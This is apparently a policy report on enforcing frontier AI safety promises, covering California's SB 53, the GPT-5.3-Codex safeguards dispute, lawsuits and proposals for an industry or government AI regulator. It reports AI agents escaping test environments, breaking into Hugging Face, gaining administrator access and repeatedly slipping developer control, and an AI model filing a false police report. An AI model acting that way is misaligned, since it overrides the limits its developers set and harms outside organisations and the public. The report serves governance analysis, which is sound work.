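The company also usually judges whether its model has reached the danger level that triggers a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But larger fines for breaking promises about dangerous models would add to it, because a company would gain more by concluding that its model isn't dangerous.

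The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the law's open-ended approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best safety practices. This is a fair reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company write its own, since an outside expert body could write them, as Gallagher suggests.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 involved a disagreement about how to read one row of a table. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, the lower of its two danger levels, for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to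 stop a model from acting against its developer while staff are using it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that can work independently for long periods, an ability its framework calls "long-range autonomy". The framework mentions this condition in the column that describes the risks, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards.

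OpenAI's reading has some basis. According to the risk column, a model able to both hack and work alone for a long time could get around OpenAI's monitoring, and the misalignment safeguards exist to prevent that. OpenAI could reasonably have intended to require them only for such models. But it didn't write that, and someone who read only the list of requirements would conclude that OpenAI needed the safeguards.

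OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning. It also explained that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed employees' use of the model after the fact, so it couldn't block a harmful action in time. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. So if the requirement did apply, OpenAI had probably not met it.

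It was also uncertain whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests, including a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's objection that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

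OpenAI wasn't sure that the model had High hacking ability, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, yet it concluded that the model fell short of High. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. OpenAI maintains that it complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has not since announced any finding on the allegation.

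It is hard to predict what a court would have done. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous clause against whoever wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would count against the companies that wrote them. But SB 53 imposes a penalty, and judges are usually reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Until someone tests this in court, companies have reason to think that ambiguity protects them.

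### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

Between late September and mid-November 2026, plaintiffs filed three lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. None is a class action seeking compensation for victims.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the Joint Commitment. LASST alleges under California's computer crime law that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

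LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That removes the most obvious defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI knew it was running hacking tests and had seen signs that agents were getting onto the internet, but it says it didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face. California law also generally limits private suits of this kind to people who have lost something themselves, so LASST may first have to show that it has the right to sue over a break-in at someone else's company.

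The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued in mid-November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

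The case doesn't depend on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading the public, and its public nuisance law. OpenAI's specific assurances about testing now count against it, because a deception claim depends on what the company said. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so it could also reach a developer that had promised nothing. This partly offsets the weakness in SB 53 that lets a company protect itself by promising less.

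The penalties could also be larger. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. It is unclear whether a court would count OpenAI's statements in a similar way.

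OpenAI disputes the state's account and says it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. The attorney general says the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state with subpoena power has trouble getting the records, an assessor who needs the company's permission can expect even more trouble.

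Four nonprofits have brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies keep building systems they can't control, and cites incidents such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, fines and compensation after a catastrophe wouldn't be enough, which is a reason to ask a court to act beforehand. But a judge may be unwilling to supervise five companies' safety practices under a general consumer law.

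Old promises are harder to enforce. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original nonprofit mission after taking his money, but a jury decided he had waited too long to sue, as The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. Delay could also be a problem for enforcing promises about training and testing, because outsiders may not learn of a breach for years.

The lawsuits could also lead companies to disclose less. If detailed assurances about testing lead to deception claims, cautious lawyers will advise companies to give fewer of them. Laws that require companies to publish specific information would limit this effect, but SB 53 does so only in part.

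### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Research on air pollution offers some evidence about what makes companies keep such promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Companies that accepted this offer were in effect promising to police themselves. Short and Toffel used statistical models to test under what conditions these companies went on to improve their compliance.

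Companies were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

To explain the result about threats, Short and Toffel argue that some companies police themselves partly because they think they should, and that a threat can weaken this motive. Threats may also bring in companies that never meant to change and sign only to avoid trouble. Neither explanation implies that penalties are useless, but a regulator that threatens a company into signing a promise still has to inspect the company to find out whether it keeps the promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

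By this standard, the Joint Commitment started reasonably well, because the six companies signed it with little immediate threat of a federal law. But AI lacks close monitoring. Bonta told reporters in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise in AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the office investigated OpenAI's tests only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Regular inspections of how companies test and use their models would be closer to what worked for the Clean Air Act. They would have to cover all the leading developers, because surveillance of competitors also helped.

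The comparison has important weaknesses. The study was observational, and regulators choose which plants to watch, so closely watched companies may have differed in other ways. The plants had also promised to obey public law, including emission limits that the government had set and knew how to measure, whereas an AI developer promises to follow a framework it wrote itself. The plants' owners also didn't face the kind of race described earlier, in which a company that falls behind may never catch up.

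## Industry regulators under government supervision

The plants in Short and Toffel's study policed themselves best when government inspectors watched them closely. Supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body answers to a government agency, makes that arrangement permanent. In 2026 Google and the head of its AI laboratory proposed this for AI. Some of their rivals wanted the government to do more of the regulating itself.

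### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how self-regulation and state enforcement should fit together is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should answer a breach with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid, because most cases should end near the bottom:

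1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Suspension of the company's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

Some companies break a rule by mistake and will fix the problem once someone points it out. Others break it because they expect to profit from it, and only a penalty will make them stop. A regulator can't tell them apart in advance, so it starts gently and learns from how each company responds.

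Persuasion works better when the company knows that something worse may follow, but one enormous penalty isn't enough. In an invented example, a breach saves a company $10 million, and the agency's only sanction is a ban that would cost the company $2 billion. Because a ban also hurts customers, the agency might impose it for a minor breach only one time in a thousand. The expected cost is then $2 million, so the breach is still profitable. If the agency could instead impose a $20 million fine, and did so 80% of the time, the expected cost would be $16 million, more than the breach saves. Agencies therefore need the moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid, which they are more likely to use.

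Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom, and the state takes more control if the industry abuses its freedom. One level up is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, an agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. California's SB 53 comes close to this model, but no official can reject a company's framework for being too weak.

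Gradual escalation depends on the regulator getting a second chance. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected that escalating gradually may be the wrong approach to catastrophic risks, where it is too dangerous for a regulator to start with persuasion. In AI, persuasion seems a fine response to a late report, but not to a model that is about to give thousands of people the ability to make a biological weapon.

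In the United States, officials have mild ways to influence AI companies and occasionally use severe ones, but apart from lawsuits they have little in between. They can invite executives to meetings, and California can seek small fines. The most severe measure came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

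### How FINRA works

The usual model for an AI regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 brokers. It is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its legal basis is a 1938 law that let brokers' associations regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

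FINRA membership is compulsory for almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public. This removes the adverse selection problem that Responsible Care had, since a firm that finds the rules too strict can't stay out. Members fund FINRA through fees based on their income, staff numbers and trading. FINRA also collects fines, but restricts how it spends them so that its staff don't gain by punishing people.

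FINRA must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, three from large firms and one from mid-size firms. Without reserved seats, the biggest firms could easily dominate a body they largely fund.

FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can demand records and testimony, and someone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

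FINRA's penalties cover most of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, from warnings and fines to suspension and expulsion. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion generally puts a firm out of business. FINRA can't prosecute anyone, but it can refer a case to the government.

In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from closing a business without a government agency's agreement. A private AI regulator that tried to ban a model on its own authority could face the same challenge.

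### How well FINRA works

The most informative study of the industry is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), in which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as regulatory sanctions, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing and customer complaints that ended in a payment.

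About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed many other offenders.

These results reflect badly on FINRA, which could bar more repeat offenders than it does. But they don't measure how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because no comparable group of American brokers works without a regulator. Researchers could do this study only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, and they couldn't do the same study of AI companies.

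Critics also fault FINRA for leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities cases thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

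FINRA's authority also has gaps. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, and FINRA and its predecessor examined it regularly. But Madoff ran his fraud, the largest Ponzi scheme in history, through an investment advisory business in the same building, over which FINRA had no direct authority. An AI regulator would have a similar gap if it checked only released models while the dangerous work took place in a test environment.

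### What AI would need

Frontier AI lacks nearly everything that makes FINRA work:

| | Brokerage | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms | Voluntary |
| Rules | One rulebook, which the SEC approves | Each company's own framework |
| Inspection | FINRA can demand records and testimony | Assessors see what their contracts allow |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from all members | Companies, donors and volunteers |
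| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion, which closes the firm | Embarrassment, unless a company breaks a state law |
| Number of companies | More than 3,000 | About half a dozen leading developers |
| Measuring harm | Complaints, losses and trading records | Few agreed measures |

Congress could supply the first five by passing a law, but the last two are harder. If FINRA expels one small brokerage, the customers move their accounts and the market is barely affected. An AI regulator that shut out OpenAI would cut off a very large number of customers and lose about a sixth of its own income, so it would hesitate, and OpenAI would know that. The regulator would need several lesser penalties, such as delaying one release or restricting who may use a model.

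Measurement matters because experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is too dangerous to release, and some of the possible harm is irreversible. By contrast, a broker who steals from a customer has clearly done something wrong, and the customer can get the money back.

Electricity may be a closer model. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for power grids, covering operational practices that customers never see, such as training operators and cutting back trees near power lines. NERC's standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout that began with overgrown trees and a failed alarm system in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people. In 2005 Congress passed a law to make the standards compulsory and put them under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can approve a standard or send it back. That law gave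 the commission explicit legal authority to oversee a body of this kind, although Kahn writes that only the SEC has such authority.

A voluntary industry body can become a compulsory one, but in this case the change came only after a disaster, and the compulsory standards didn't take effect until 2007.

### The companies' proposals in 2026

The best-known proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposes a standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would test models' capabilities to decide which count as "frontier." At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have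 to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it "thoughtful", and that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have it working before the end of the year. In mid-September, however, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it.

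A month before Hassabis's essay, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would initially require less than Hassabis's proposal. Before releasing a much-changed frontier model, a company would attest that it had followed its own framework. Outside auditors would check compliance once a year, using a standard set of documents, and send their reports to FARO in confidence. The company could respond to the findings before the auditors finalised them. Compulsory tests against common standards might come later. Google describes bodies like FARO as enforcing binding rules, but doesn't say that FARO could block a release.

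Anthropic (2026) wants a government agency with real power over model releases and sets out options for how it might work. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but they would also have to publish risk reports and let an independent evaluator review them. If the reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or the findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could fine the company, stop it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as an FAA for AI and Hassabis's as a FINRA for AI.

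Anthropic also suggests ways to stop the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to ask a court to act, or it might not be allowed to rely on its own assessment of risk. Under the second option, if the company and its evaluator both judged a model safe, the agency could not act even if its own scientists disagreed. The evaluator would then effectively decide whether the agency could step in, so it would matter a great deal who chose and paid the evaluator. This limit is understandable from a company whose models the government had just restricted, or was about to, but it gives up one of the main advantages of a public agency.

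OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models by agreement with their developers. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI's job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

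That last clause is the weakest part of the plan. If CAISI can evaluate eight models in a year and companies submit twelve, four could be released without a finished evaluation. A company with something to hide would have reason to submit its model when CAISI was busiest. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's text, suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

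The latest and strongest proposal, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, against standards that governments set. It also calls for legal limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, with stricter limits as the systems become more independent. Governments would get powers in advance to impose conditions on deployment and, if necessary, to restrict a developer's access to computing power.

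Meta rejects the premise of reviewing models before release, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, and doesn't mention outside audits. Its offer to share partly trained models would let officials see a model earlier than most of the other plans would, but would give them no power to act on what they saw.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who can stop a release | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
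| Hassabis | The standards body | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | Advice on security and staff vetting; possible slowdown |
| Google | Each company at first, then FARO | Nobody outside the company, as far as Google states | Standards for building models, but checks mainly before release |
| Anthropic | Each company, within requirements set by law | A government agency, possibly through a court | Security rules, and risk reports on riskier internal models |
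| OpenAI | Congress and CAISI, with each company writing its framework | Only the developer | Periodic outside assessments |
| Microsoft | Governments | The government | Legal limits on autonomous AI research |
| Meta | No outside rule-writer proposed | Only the developer | Government sees models during training, without control |

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these plans because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. The pre-release review in Hassabis's plan would not have covered it. Anthropic's risk reports would cover much riskier models that a company "deploys internally", which might not include one still in training. OpenAI's plan does better in one respect, since its periodic assessments would cover how a company monitors its models internally. But it requires companies to report only safety incidents that involve "deployed models". OpenAI proposed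 that wording in June, when its agents had already begun getting onto the internet.

Microsoft's plan might have reached the research model, depending on how the law defined autonomous research, but Microsoft wrote it after the incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to the evaluators' own proposals, would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI was backing in mid-September. It has not become law. If it did, it would fix one of the worst weaknesses of the current contracts, which let a developer end an evaluator's access whenever it likes.

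Giving evaluators access wouldn't by itself make a company act on what they found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluations also need measurement standards and a duty to fix deficiencies, or they may become a "checkbox exercise".

Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace the states' rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes. Khan warns that the order matters. If Congress overrode SB 53 on the day it passed a federal law, and CAISI then needed three years to develop its tests, companies would face neither SB 53 nor the federal tests during those years.

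### Speed, expertise and early laws

Defenders of self-regulation usually argue first that it is faster. Google argues that frontier AI changes too quickly for traditional bureaucracy, and that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries and update its standards as the technology changes. OpenAI wrote new monitoring rules within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, which supports the argument about speed.

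A supervised body is slower than a company. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, and FINRA often consults its members before that. An AI body that had to follow the same process might get a test approved only after three newer models had replaced the one it was meant for. An agency could let urgent rules take effect at once and review them afterwards, as the SEC does for some routine changes.

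The argument about expertise is stronger. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said nobody in government can get AI oversight right, and would rather let companies "define reasonable boundaries" (Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*). Recent events at CAISI support his argument. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. A government that won't hire people from AI companies will struggle to find anyone who knows how those companies train their models.

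However, a shortage of experts need not be permanent. The Food and Drug Administration learned to assess medical devices that use AI, though it hadn't invented the technology. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI and judged accountability "strong" under the agency, which had authorised over 1,250 of these devices by early 2025 and can order recalls and withdraw its permission. Rost was the only rater, however, and most of these devices are far simpler than a frontier model.

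Legislating too early also risks tying a rule to the technology of the day and making it hard to change. The 10²⁶-operation threshold in the California and New York laws is probably an example, since it may already miss some capable models. Londono, writing for Cato, calls the voluntary framework "in many ways a positive step". A voluntary rule that turns out badly is easier to drop than a statute, but so is one that works well and has become inconvenient for companies, as happened with their pledges to pause.

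Critics are more concerned with who decides how companies are overseen. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objects that the Joint Commitment lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is a problem even when companies act in good faith, because they don't bear most of the harm to other people. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes the middle position that voluntary rules can work if they are backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

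Some of the companies' own staff also want government oversight. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes a July letter in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help buy time and strengthen oversight. These employees know the technology as well as the executives who say that outsiders can't understand it.

### Rules that keep rivals out

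Smaller developers worry instead that the leading companies will write rules no one else can afford to follow. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the competitors pushing back against the leaders' calls for regulation. Suppose required audits, tests and paperwork cost $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 25% for one that earns $200 million. The larger company might welcome the requirements even if they did nothing for safety.

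Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. The effect on start-ups depends on where the threshold is set. Anthropic's plan would cover only developers that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, so the smaller company in the example would probably be exempt. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but a small company that built a frontier model would face the same tests as Google.

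The conflict can't be avoided completely. A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its developer has 50 employees or 50,000, so exempting small companies leaves a gap. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does, would help without weakening the tests. Cohere also has its own interests, and its safety framework came last in SaferAI's study.

The leaders could also shape the rules without mentioning their rivals. Khan points out that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies, and argues that a "neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* similarly criticizes Google's proposal for a special regulator for catastrophic risks and mostly existing law for everything else, because this division influences which harms lawmakers regard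 as urgent.

### Government regulators can be captured too

Moving the rules into a government agency doesn't necessarily stop companies from shaping them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

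American airline regulation is the classic case of a regulator favouring established companies. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. Congress removed the board's control over entry and fares soon afterwards. An AI agency that licensed models could favour established developers in the same way, and because there are only a few of them, it would hear regularly from the same companies.

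Agencies can also fail through lack of skill. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 but never took the basic step of checking with an independent party that his trades had happened. Resources seem to matter as well. In 2012, a reform moved medium-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators but left the rules much the same. The economists Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found that these advisers became 30% to 40% more likely to receive customer complaints after the move.

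Hiring from the industry doesn't always lead to regulatory capture, though people often see it as a sign of capture. Wheeler had run the main lobbying groups for cable television and mobile phones before he chaired the FCC. In 2015 he pushed through rules on internet access that both industries fought hard. Khan thinks an AI regulator will have to hire from AI companies, and recommends that former employees stay out of decisions about their old employers.

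To prevent capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, which would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue. An industry would then have to win over its critics as well as its regulator, although it could try to capture the group too. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want civil society represented in the rules for AI.

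The companies' proposals provide for only limited independent scrutiny. Hassabis would put independent experts on the board of his standards body, and Anthropic would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a company. Under Google's plan, only FARO would receive the final audit reports, so a campaigner who suspected that FARO had been too lenient with a developer could not check the report.
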